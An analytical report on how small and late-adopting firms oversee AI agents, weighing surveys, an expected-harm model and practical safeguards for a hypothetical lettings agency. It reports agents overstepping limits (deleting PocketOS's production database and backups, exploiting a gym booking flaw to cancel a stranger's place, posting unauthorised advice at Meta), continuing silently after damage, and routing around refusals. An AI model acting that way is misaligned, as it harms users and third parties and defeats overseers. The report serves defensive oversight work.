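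The Office for Statistics Regulation, in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, asked DSIT to state the survey's margins of error more plainly. Only 155 large businesses took part in the survey, which implies a margin of at least seven points either way. That margin is far too small to explain the 55-point gap in incident plans.

Cyber security is a reasonable stand-in for some parts of AI oversight. If the lettings agency's AI agent emails the wrong bank details to 40 tenants, a plan that names who cancels the agent's access and who rings the tenants helps, whatever caused the mistake. Reviewing suppliers also resembles checking an AI vendor. Large firms more often have such plans and review their suppliers, which supports premise 2 on size.

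But cyber security is a poor guide to everyday monitoring, because security tools mostly look for intruders. An agent that marks a broken boiler as repaired is using a valid account to do a permitted job, so it would not look suspicious. A property manager might notice the mistake even at a firm with no cyber security.

The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the gap too. A plumber with two employees is unlikely to have a "formal incident response plan", but could still disconnect a faulty system at once. However, the plumber may not know which passwords to cancel, and writing a plan would reveal that.

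Outside providers make up for some of what smaller firms lack. They are most common among small and medium-sized businesses, while large ones probably rely more on their own staff. Some businesses told DSIT's interviewers that they valued having a provider available day and night, which would help if an agent went wrong on a Friday evening. But the provider would have to know that the agent exists and what it is supposed to do, and more than half of micro businesses have no provider.

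Someone in a firm can also spot a problem but lack the power to fix it. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business had pointed out that its new customer-management software didn't support multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password), but the business adopted it anyway. In the formula for catching mistakes, this firm had the skill (k) to recognise the problem, but nobody used the authority (a) to stop it.

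### Specialists who can't say how to stop an AI system

ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 people how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, a kind of oversight that is part of their job. Most (56%) didn't know, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. About four in five of those who gave a time therefore expected to manage it within the hour, so not knowing was a more common problem than expecting to need longer.

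ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly.

A privacy officer who answers "don't know" may have a colleague in IT who could stop the system quickly, so the poll is a better measure of what individuals know than of what organisations can do. ISACA also sells AI qualifications and published no split by size, which makes the poll weak evidence on whether small firms or late adopters do worse. It does suggest that much confusion can remain even where organisations employ specialists.

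*Navigating the Age of AI* (2026), which the research company IDC produced for another seller, the accounting-software company Sage, does split its answers by size. In it, 84% of micro businesses and 65% of small ones said they were unprepared for AI-related threats or had taken only early steps. The direction matches the British figures, but these answers concern readiness for attackers who use AI, not the ability to oversee one's own AI. Because of this and Sage's commercial interest, the report adds very little.

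### What self-reported surveys miss

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* criticises other surveys for leaving out small organisations without IT professionals, or for collecting answers only online. Both criticisms apply to much of the evidence above. ISACA polled the kinds of professionals that most small firms don't employ, and Fifth Quadrant recruited through an online business panel.

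Random sampling makes the respondents more representative, but their answers can still be inaccurate. "Regular testing" is as vague as "evaluated" in the hospital survey. In the Australian index, 81% of firms in the lowest band said they had AI standards or guidelines, yet they had only four or five of the 45 practices in place.

These errors probably differ by size. DSIT asked each business for the person most responsible for cyber security. At 38% of micro businesses this was the owner or the chief executive, who is likely to know what everyone does. An IT director at a company with 3,000 staff may know the policy but have little idea how many people follow it. For this reason too, surveys may overstate practice more at large firms than at small ones, which would make the true gap between them narrower than the reported one.

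### Banks, law firms and local government

There is less evidence on how oversight varies with size among banks, law firms and local governments. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed about 120 financial firms. Of these, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The firms understood models from outside suppliers less well than their own. Similarly, US hospitals that built models were more likely to check them. AI bought from suppliers seems harder to oversee, even for institutions with large compliance departments.

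The American Bar Association's 2024 survey found that 46% of respondents at law firms with at least 100 lawyers used AI, compared with 18% of those practising alone. These figures measure only adoption, and a lawyer who works alone and reads every draft may oversee AI very well. Surveys of local government have also mostly asked about AI use and the obstacles to it.

### Schools

State schools in Britain are the main exception to the pattern by size. DSIT asked schools and businesses the same question about AI security. Among those using or considering AI, 56% of primary schools and 59% of secondary schools had practices for managing the risks, compared with 24% of businesses. The figure was 66% at further education colleges and only 49% at universities, which are much larger than primary schools. But the survey included only 33 colleges and 49 universities, so the differences among institutions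 may be due to chance.

Primary schools seldom have a cyber security team, but they have governors who expect reports. About 60% update their governors or senior managers on cyber security at least quarterly. 83% have a formal cyber security policy, compared with 36% of businesses. Having to answer to somebody may matter as much as having specialists. But a school can adopt a policy and ignore it, so schools' true lead over businesses is probably smaller than the gap between those two percentages.

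*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 US school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Teachers in 90% of schools were using AI by June 2025, but only 64% of schools had given staff any training on it, and 58% of principals said no written policy was in place.

Campos and Singleton explain this with a simple model. A school adopts AI if the tool is useful on its own, for example for planning lessons, but invests in training and rules only if the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost. Nearly every school can therefore adopt a cheap, handy tool while many never make that investment. Training and rules cost less per school in a large district, because one policy and one training course can serve all its schools.

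An index of how far schools had integrated AI combined answers about training, policies, AI use and several other topics. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored slightly lower. A school one standard deviation more disadvantaged than average scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would move it from the middle of the ranking to about the 46th or 47th percentile. Among public schools, district size explained about 36% of this gap, while spending per pupil and spending on administration did not explain it.

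After adjustment, private schools scored about 0.39 standard deviations below traditional public schools, and charter schools, which are publicly funded but largely run themselves, scored about 0.33 below. These gaps are several times larger than the gap associated with disadvantage, even though many private schools serve wealthy families. Similarly, the gap between independent hospitals and those in systems was far wider than the gap between small and large hospitals. In both cases, sharing staff and rules with other sites seems to help more than a site's own size or wealth.

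Besides oversight, the index counts whether a school encourages pupils to use AI, plans to invest in it or has AI tutoring, so a careful school that limits AI would score lower. Older figures on specific kinds of support show wider gaps by wealth. The research institute RAND found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. In a separate RAND survey, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools had guidance on using AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools.

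Campos and Singleton tested whether the schools that ignored their survey differed from those that answered. They offered randomly chosen principals a guaranteed payment, which raised response rates by 35% to 47% and brought in principals who would not otherwise have answered. The gaps stayed about the same. None of the other surveys here included such a test, and one would be useful for the hospital survey.

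## Whether weaker oversight leads to more harm

Small, independent and inexperienced firms tend to have fewer checks on their AI. That makes them less safe only if the checks prevent damage, as premise 3 assumes. The risk of each use is the failure rate p, times the share of failures that nobody catches in time (1 − c), times the average loss L. A firm that uses a system N times can therefore expect a total harm of:

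N × p × (1 − c) × L

Two hypothetical firms use the same AI agent, which fails on 0.1% of its actions. The early adopter's monitoring team catches 90% of the failures, while the late adopter catches 20%.

| In one year | Early adopter | Late adopter | 1,000 late adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Caught in time | 900 | 2 | 2,000 |
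| Not caught | 100 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Not caught per 10,000 actions | 1 | 8 | 8 |

If every failure does the same amount of harm, the late adopter does much less harm in total than the early one, but eight times as much per action. A thousand late adopters running ten million actions between them let 8,000 failures through, while the early adopter would let through 1,000 if it ran the same number of actions.

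The late adopter would be as safe per action as the early one if its p × L were an eighth as large. An agent that failed half as often, on tasks where a mistake did a quarter as much harm, would achieve this. Late adopters might well achieve part of that reduction.

### What a firm gains by waiting

The agent that a firm buys in 2028 will probably make fewer mistakes than the one its rival bought in 2025, but it will also be able to do more. If the newer system fails a quarter as often, but a typical failure does ten times as much harm because it pays the wrong person instead of producing a badly written letter, the expected harm per use is two and a half times as high. The rival can buy the same agent in 2028, but it will already have had three years of practice with systems whose mistakes did less harm.

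Late adopters can also learn from other firms' failures. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that, after a series of outages at Amazon's online shop, an internal note listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". A firm that waits can use the practices Amazon develops.

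But news of a failure doesn't seem to prevent the next one. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Nine months later, another agent did much the same to a small software company, PocketOS. In October 2026, an agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup had also failed, and the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Small firms benefit most reliably from the lessons of these failures when suppliers build those lessons into their products.

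A late adopter may also want an agent for only one or two jobs, which lowers L if the agent can reach nothing else. But firms often grant more access than the job needs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave their agents more privileges than necessary. At the lettings agency, the office manager's login may open the inbox, the accounts and every tenant's file. An agent using that login can reach all of them, even if its only job is to arrange viewings.

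Perhaps the best argument for the small firm is that its owner is close to the work. An owner who reads the agent's messages and knows that a boiler is still broken raises c at almost no cost, so the 20% in the example may be too low. If the owner caught 60% of failures, the late adopter would let through four per 10,000 actions instead of eight, which is still four times the early adopter's rate. The owner can catch only the mistakes that show up in messages or in the work itself, and has less time to stop an agent that takes 50 actions between checks.

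### When agents damaged the firms that used them

PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers.

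*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains how this could happen. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a sort of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave it access to the whole Railway account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but its setup process didn't make clear which to choose. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once.

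Railway recovered the data from its own systems and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. Every later customer has that protection, even without knowing about PocketOS. But Abdelwahab writes that many newer customers arrive through an AI agent, and that their levels of experience vary much more than those of the engineers Railway originally served. These customers may be even more likely to accept whatever token they are given.

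PocketOS lacked a token with narrow permissions, a backup that could survive the loss of the original, and a pause before irreversible actions. A person watching the agent would hardly have helped, because the damage took nine seconds. In the formula c = r × v × k × a, that puts a, the chance of acting in time, close to zero however skilled the staff are.

A large firm had a similar problem with access. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Amazon disputes this. It says the interruption was brief and affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause the same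 problem with any tool. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Even by Amazon's account, the missing safeguard was a limit on access. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems.

At Meta, the missing safeguard was a check on an AI agent's advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. By following it, the employee exposed company and user data for more than two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The employee could have prevented the exposure by rejecting the agent's answer,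 but didn't recognise that it was wrong.

Something similar happened during Amazon's shop outages in March 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes Amazon as saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* puts the orders lost in one of that month's outages at 6.3 million. Amazon denies that faulty AI-written code was the cause, but the figure suggests how large L can be when a dominant firm's systems fail.

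These cases support premise 3 only in part. Better controls at the deployer would probably have prevented or limited the damage each time, so what the deployer does matters. But Amazon and Meta failed despite having about as much oversight capacity as any firm in the world. At PocketOS and in Amazon's cloud division, the control that would have helped most was a limit set in advance, which takes far less staff time than continuous monitoring.

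A handful of incidents also can't show which kind of firm has more of them per use of AI. Reporters watch Amazon and Meta closely, while most small firms that lose a database never appear in the news. The PocketOS case became well known because its founder wrote about it publicly.

### Why counting incidents can mislead

A survey could avoid the bias of news reports by asking firms of every size how many incidents they have had. Britain does this for cyber security, and the results seem to contradict premise 3. DSIT found that 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported having a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 65% of medium-sized businesses and 69% of large ones, even though the large businesses had many more safeguards.

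One reason is that a large business has more staff, more accounts and more for an attacker to steal. Suppose every employee in a firm has the same independent chance of bringing in a breach. A firm of five would have a 42% chance of a breach if each employee's chance were about 10% a year, while a firm of 1,000 would have a 69% chance if each employee's were about 0.12%. The chance per employee would then be almost 90 times higher in the micro business. That estimate isn't believable either, because DSIT counts a business once whether it had one breach or 500, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether breaches are measured per business or per employee.

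The other reason is that DSIT counts only the breaches and attacks that a business identified and was willing to report. If 80% of businesses of every size had actually had one, the published figures would result if just over half of the affected micro businesses and 86% of the affected large businesses noticed and reported it. Better oversight would then explain the whole gap, by making more breaches visible.

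Breaches also differ in seriousness. About half of the businesses that reported a breach had experienced only phishing. The median cost of the most disruptive breach was £0, but one in 20 cost at least £4,000 at micro and small businesses and at least £10,000 at larger ones. A £4,000 loss is £800 per person in a firm of five, while a £10,000 loss is £10 per person in a firm of 1,000.

A survey of AI incidents would have the same problems. In the example at the start, the early adopter would have 900 caught failures to report and the late adopter two. The early adopter would appear to fail four and a half times as often per action, even though both firms use the same agent and the late adopter lets through eight times as many failures per action.

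Choi cites IBM's finding that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. To judge whether this supports premise 3, we need to know how many organisations without incidents also lacked them. The finding would be strong evidence if most of those organisations had such controls, but would show almost nothing if nearly all of them lacked the controls too.

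Researchers could run a better test by planting known errors in the work of agents at many firms and recording how many each firm caught. This could measure c directly, without relying on firms to notice their own failures. Comparing losses would still require data on the consequences of the errors that nobody caught.

### When a more capable system makes a firm worse off

Without good incident data, theory can at least show how weak oversight might turn a better product into a worse outcome. Choi models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is:

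π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α ÷ (α + d)] × λαθ − d

θ is the system's capability, and μ measures how well the firm has prepared its work for AI. The first two terms are the value of what the AI does minus the rising cost of fitting it into the firm. The third is the expected loss from breaches. The chance of a breach, α ÷ (α + d), rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ is high if the firm has weak governance, meaning few limits on how far damage can spread.

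The important assumption is that damage depends on capability, θ. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems broader access, because that is how they get the most value from them, and that weak governance can't contain this access. Choi doesn't claim that a more capable system is more harmful in itself.

When λθ is greater than 1, the firm's best level of security spending is α(√(λθ) − 1). Substituting this into the profit gives:

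π = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

An increase in θ now adds to the benefit through θ and to the security burden through 2√(λθ). While θ is below λ, the burden grows faster than the benefit, so more capability hurts the firm. Once θ exceeds λ, more capability helps again, though the firm may need much more of it to recover what it lost.

Choi illustrates this with an upgrade from a system with θ = 0.5 to one with θ = 2, setting μ at 2 and basing λ on the average cost of a data breach in each industry. Retail has a λ of 0.71, and the upgrade raises the firm's value from 2.30 to 3.42. Healthcare has a λ of 2, and the same upgrade more than halves the firm's value. Working through the formulas for healthcare shows why:

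| Healthcare firm, λ = 2 | Older system | More capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI's work, less the cost of fitting it in | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Expected loss from breaches | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Security spending | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Value to the firm | 1.13 | 0.50 |

The more capable system does more valuable work even though the firm deploys it less widely (1.0 instead of 1.5). But breach losses and security spending together double, and this increase outweighs the gain.

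A well-informed firm in this position would keep its older system. Choi calls this a "sandboxing trap". Firms with weak governance would then adopt late by choice, and the delay would protect them. But a firm can only make this choice reliably if it knows its own λ. Suppose the healthcare firm assumes that a breach would hurt it no more than a retailer. It upgrades, deploys the new system widely, spends little on security and expects a value of 3.42. By the same formulas, its actual value is about −2.24. Firms with weak governance seem especially likely to make this mistake, because a firm that doesn't know what its agent can access can't estimate how much a breach would hurt it.

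Outsiders also bear some of the loss, as PocketOS's customers did. In Choi's example for financial services, outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does. The best level of deployment for the firm is 1.84. If a regulator could limit deployment but not set the firm's security spending, the best level for society would be 0.26.

Choi's numbers are illustrative, and no dataset yet records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability. The model is also about breaches, so it applies only loosely to an agent that marks the wrong repair as finished. But in the model, a late adopter loses by buying a better product only if it gives the new system more access than the old one had. If access stays the same, the damage no longer rises with θ and the firm always gains from the upgrade.

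### When many small firms fail together

The thousand late adopters in the earlier example let 8,000 failures through each year. If every failure has its own cause, the total will stay close to 8,000 every year. But firms that use the same model can also fail for the same reason.

Suppose that the agent normally never fails, but each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes it fail on 10% of that year's actions. In a year with a faulty update, each firm would have 1,000 failures and miss 800 of them, so the thousand firms together would miss 800,000. The average over many years is still 8,000 missed failures a year, but all of the harm occurs in about one year out of a hundred, at every firm at once.

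Insurers worry about this problem, which PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes as accumulation risk, where one shared model or event causes simultaneous losses. An insurer can plan for a steady flow of separate claims much more easily than for a thousand in the same week. Each loss may also grow because help is harder to get. A lettings agency whose agent has sent out the wrong bank details can normally ring its IT contractor, but the contractor may have 40 other clients with the same fault at the same time.

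Small firms are probably more exposed to this than large ones. They tend to buy the same ready-made products, leave the settings alone and accept updates as they come. A bank that tests each version before using it might find the fault first, or at least have an older version to go back to.

Large organisations can still fail together when they all respond to the same threat. In November 2026, outages hit banks, airlines and the US National Security Agency's network for classified information within a few weeks. AI had been finding serious security flaws, and IT teams hurried to fix them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the fixes caused system failures. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and NSA sources gave Congress a similar explanation. These organisations were hurrying for the same reason,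 but they did not share a faulty AI model, and their large IT departments didn't prevent the outages.

A clear advantage of sharing a model is that firms can pool their failures, as small clinics could pool their cases to check a model. The thousand firms in the example catch 2,000 failures a year between them. If they reported even a tenth of those, the vendor would have 200 cases to use in finding the cause.

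## Safeguards a small deployer can run

A token with narrower access would probably have saved PocketOS's database, even though nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. A firm sets such a limit once, and it still applies when staff are away or busy. Other safeguards protect a firm only while someone with the right skills maintains them.

A firm without specialists can run one-decision safeguards, which keep working once they are set up. Continuing safeguards depend on someone to run them and interpret the results. If the person responsible for an AI agent leaves and the firm takes three months to replace them, red-teaming stops, and its last results go out of date with the next update. The monitoring software may still produce charts, but nobody can judge whether a dip is due to chance, and nobody reads the logs. A £200 payment limit, however, still blocks a payment of £2,000, and last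 night's backup still exists.

### What a single decision can do

In the formula p × (1 − c) × L, red-teaming lowers p, the chance of a mistake, by finding faults that someone can fix. Monitoring and log analysis raise c, the chance that someone catches the mistake. One-decision safeguards mostly lower L, the loss from a mistake nobody catches, so they help even when c is zero.

Suppose the lettings agency holds £300,000 of rent and lets its AI agent pay contractors. If the AI agent has full access to the account, a fault that starts on Friday morning could empty it by Monday. If the bank caps the AI agent at £200 per payment and £1,000 a day, the same fault can cost at most £3,000 over those three days, even if nobody checks the account.

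| Decision | What it does while nobody notices the fault | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent its own login with narrow permissions | Keeps the agent out of everything else | Mistakes in the files and messages it can reach |
| Cap its payments and messages | Stops the loss at the cap | Small errors repeated every day |
| Make its actions reversible, for example by delaying deletions | Keeps the mistake repairable | Harm from messages that people have already acted on |
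| Require approval for payments and deletions | Holds the action until someone answers | Mistakes that people approve without reading |
| Keep backups the agent can't reach | Preserves a copy of lost files | Leaks, and the loss of work done since the last backup |
| Name someone who can switch it off | Nothing, unless the agent's access expires | Faults that nobody reports |

The last row is an exception because a person with a switch has to know that something is wrong before using it. The agency can avoid this problem by making the agent's access expire every Friday unless the named person renews it, so that the agent stops if everyone forgets about it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the stricter practice of ending access as soon as each job is complete.

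Backups and reversible actions matter because agents often don't report the damage they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed at once, but 10% found out only later. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. People are more likely to publish a disaster than a near miss, so the true share is probably lower. But the reports come mostly from programmers, who tend to keep old versions of their work, so a typical office may recover less.

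Narrow permissions can also fail if another organisation's system is badly protected. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list. According to Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*, the assistant then told the man that it couldn't put the person back. The man could have limited what the assistant did on his own computer, but it could still have exploited the gym's flaw as long as it had access to the booking site.

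An agent can overstep without exploiting any flaw. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more there than anyone wanted. The paper also notes that when a user refuses an agent's request, the agent looks for another route. It is therefore much safer to give an agent a login that can't open the accounts than to tell it not to open them.

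These safeguards also take a little more than "one decision". In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to approve payments. A small deployer should recheck permissions whenever it gives the agent a new job or connects a new tool. It should also test restoring a backup once before relying on it, since the Swedish broadcaster didn't discover that its backup had failed until it needed it.

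### When people stop reading

Of the safeguards in the table, requiring approval depends most on people's attention, even though it looks the safest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while an agent asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the agent requested a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

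Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it used to argue for its own automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no real files to lose, and a lettings manager who knows all the contractors might judge an odd payment much better than a tester judged a line of code. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

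This is a reason for the agent to ask for approval rarely. If the agency's agent handles 250 messages a week and asks for approval three times on each, staff face 150 requests each working day. If it asks only about bookings that cost money, they might face two. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly reserve approval for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. They also want the organisation, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

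People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Anthropic found that, in real use of Claude Code, users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans. Many of those rejections probably came from users who wanted the work done differently, so the figure suggests that users read plans but doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject requests. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests.

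The owner can't rely on staff to say whether they are checking the agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people who checked an agent's work less when the stakes seemed low or they were short of time, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without noticing. A simple test would be to slip in one false request a month, such as a payment to a contractor nobody has heard of, and see whether anyone refuses it.

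Attention can also decline over years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. They recommend that deployers rotate the job of overseer, train people to recognise fatigue, and keep staff practised in the work itself. A twelve-person agency could do some of this, for example by having a different negotiator approve bookings each week and handling repairs without the AI agent one day a month.

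### The lettings agency's first month

This invented plan shows what these safeguards might cost. The agency expects its agent to handle about 1,000 messages a month. The owner makes the office manager responsible for the agent, with a senior negotiator as deputy.

The agent gets its own login, which can open the enquiries inbox, the viewings calendar and the repairs list, but not the accounts, applicants' references or anyone's bank details. During the first month the agent may not move money, delete anything, turn down an applicant or close a repair request. It works only during office hours and sends at most 15 messages an hour, about two and a half times its usual rate. The agency's vendor may not offer all of these limits.

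| | What the agent may do | What staff do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Nothing | Set the limits, restore a backup, write a one-page stop plan and practise it | 8.0 |
| Week 1 | Draft replies | Read all 250 drafts before sending them | 8.3 |
| Week 2 | Send routine replies about viewings and repairs | Check 40 messages and ring five tenants | 1.8 |
| Week 3 | Also propose contractor bookings of up to £150 | The same, and approve about ten bookings | 2.1 |
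| Week 4 | The same | The same, and review the month | 4.1 |

The total is about 24 hours, or £490 at £20 per hour of staff time. The estimate allows two minutes for each message or booking and five for each phone call. Keeping up the week-3 routine for a year would take about 108 hours and cost £2,200, compared with £60,000 for a specialist.

For the weekly sample, the office manager reads the 25 messages that look riskiest, such as those that mention gas, money or a complaint, and 15 more chosen at random. The random part has a 79% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one message in ten, but a 14% chance if the fault affects one in 100. The sample is therefore meant to find common faults, and the limits are needed to contain rare ones. The phone calls go to tenants whose repairs are supposedly finished.

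Any employee may stop the agent by disabling its login, and only the owner may restart it. They stop it if:

- a message contains bank details or another person's private information
- the agent uses a file or account that nobody gave it
- it twice in one week tells a tenant that an unfinished repair is done
- it reaches its hourly message limit
- neither the office manager nor the deputy is at work.

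These rules make a repeat of the Friday-evening email, which gave 40 tenants the wrong bank details, much less likely, because the agent is off in the evening and can't open the agency's bank details. The agent could still copy false details from a fraudster's email during the day. With the hourly limit, at most 15 tenants would receive them in the first hour, and staff would know to stop the agent when it reached the limit.

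The plan is weakest against unfair treatment. At the monthly review, the manager could check whether applicants on housing benefit waited longer for a viewing than others. But only 20 applicants might be on housing benefit, so a difference could easily be due to chance.

The checks are worth the time they take only if the agent handles enough messages. If it saves three minutes on each of 250 messages a week, it frees 12.5 hours, which easily justifies two hours of checking. If it handles only 40, the same checks use up all the time it saves. A firm with so few messages will be tempted to drop the checks and keep the agent, but it could reasonably do fewer checks and keep all the limits.

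### Sharing the skilled work

Small firms can get ongoing safeguards by sharing the cost. Forty agencies that split the cost of a £60,000 specialist would pay £1,500 each. If they all use the same product with the same permissions, the specialist can attack one test copy and share the results with all of them.

Managed service providers, the contractors that run small firms' computers, are the most obvious choice to run these safeguards. They already serve many small firms, but their quality is much less clear. The ISACA poll suggests that even technical staff may not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and SC Media reported that providers often lack a clear framework for AI risk. A provider could also copy one bad setting to 40 clients.

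The customer may be unable to tell a good provider from a bad one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), written for small businesses, refers them to a list of questions to ask their provider. The customer would learn more from a test than from the answers. It could ask the provider, without warning and outside office hours, to disconnect the AI agent, and time how long that takes. This requires no technical knowledge.

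The best evidence that pooling helps comes from hospital systems, whose members check their predictive AI much more often than independent hospitals do. Even within these systems, about a quarter of the hospitals with predictive AI had not checked most of it for accuracy. A lettings franchise could likewise choose one AI agent for all its branches and set its permissions centrally, though branch staff would still have to check the boilers. The franchise would probably have less control than a hospital system, because franchisees own their businesses and may connect other tools.

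Trade bodies reach many small firms, but most of what they offer is general. NCSC NZ's *Artificial intelligence for small business* points readers to Cyber Wardens, an Australian small-business council's training programme in basic cyber security. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* passes British government advice on AI agents to chartered accountants. In Ireland, the Small Firms Association (2026) wants public training money for schemes like its own, in which mentors help owners find uses for AI that raise productivity. It calls the scheme effective, but finding uses for AI is a different skill from checking it, so even a mentor who is good at finding uses may lead firms to adopt AI they can't check.

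Few firms seem to look to advisers for help with AI. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a survey by the Australian bank NAB, only 7% of small and medium-sized firms named guidance from a trusted adviser, such as their bank or accountant, as something that would help. The National AI Centre's *Building AI capability through collaboration* describes a plan to reach more of these firms through NAB, with lessons on finding and implementing uses for AI.

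Trade bodies might do better to arrange shared testing than to give general advice. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) suggests that organisations consider independent testing for uses of AI that need extra attention, before launch, after significant changes and at regular intervals. That is a lot for one agency to pay for, but a landlords' or letting agents' association could commission it for the few products most of its members use. The results would apply only to members that use the tested version with similar permissions, which is another reason to agree on a standard set of limits.

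### Government guidance and its uptake

The joint guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. A small firm can follow much of it, including starting with low-risk tasks, widening access in stages, and having the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain. The firm could also require a person to approve any request to delete logs. But the directorate and its partners also recommend three measures that the lettings agency cannot carry out itself: monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, running several independent monitoring systems that check one another, and regularly attacking the agent to find weaknesses.

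Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If an organisation must do all three, hardly any small firm could use an agent. The lettings agency can contain its agent fairly well and monitor some of its work, but it is unlikely to understand why the agent acts as it does.

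Australia's National AI Centre offers a simpler version for organisations that are new to AI. It divides six practices into actions for getting started and next steps. The starting actions include choosing a senior person to own AI governance, listing every AI system in use, asking suppliers for proof of testing, and making sure people can pause or shut a system down. Stress-testing is a next step. This roughly matches the division between one-decision and continuing safeguards, except that the Centre also makes keeping an alternative way to do critical work a next step. That is questionable, because an agency that has let its rent clerk go needs the alternative before launch.

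The Centre's guidance doesn't require a large staff. A small firm's owner can be the named person, according to Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* includes free templates for the policy and the list of systems.

The Australian Signals Directorate also has a guide to AI for small businesses, with a nine-point checklist. Four points concern data, such as what staff may share with an AI tool and whether the vendor will train models on it. The others include fact-checking, staff training and handling incidents. The checklist suits chatbots better than agents because none of the points covers what the AI may do without approval. A firm could tick all nine and still give an agent full access to its bank account.

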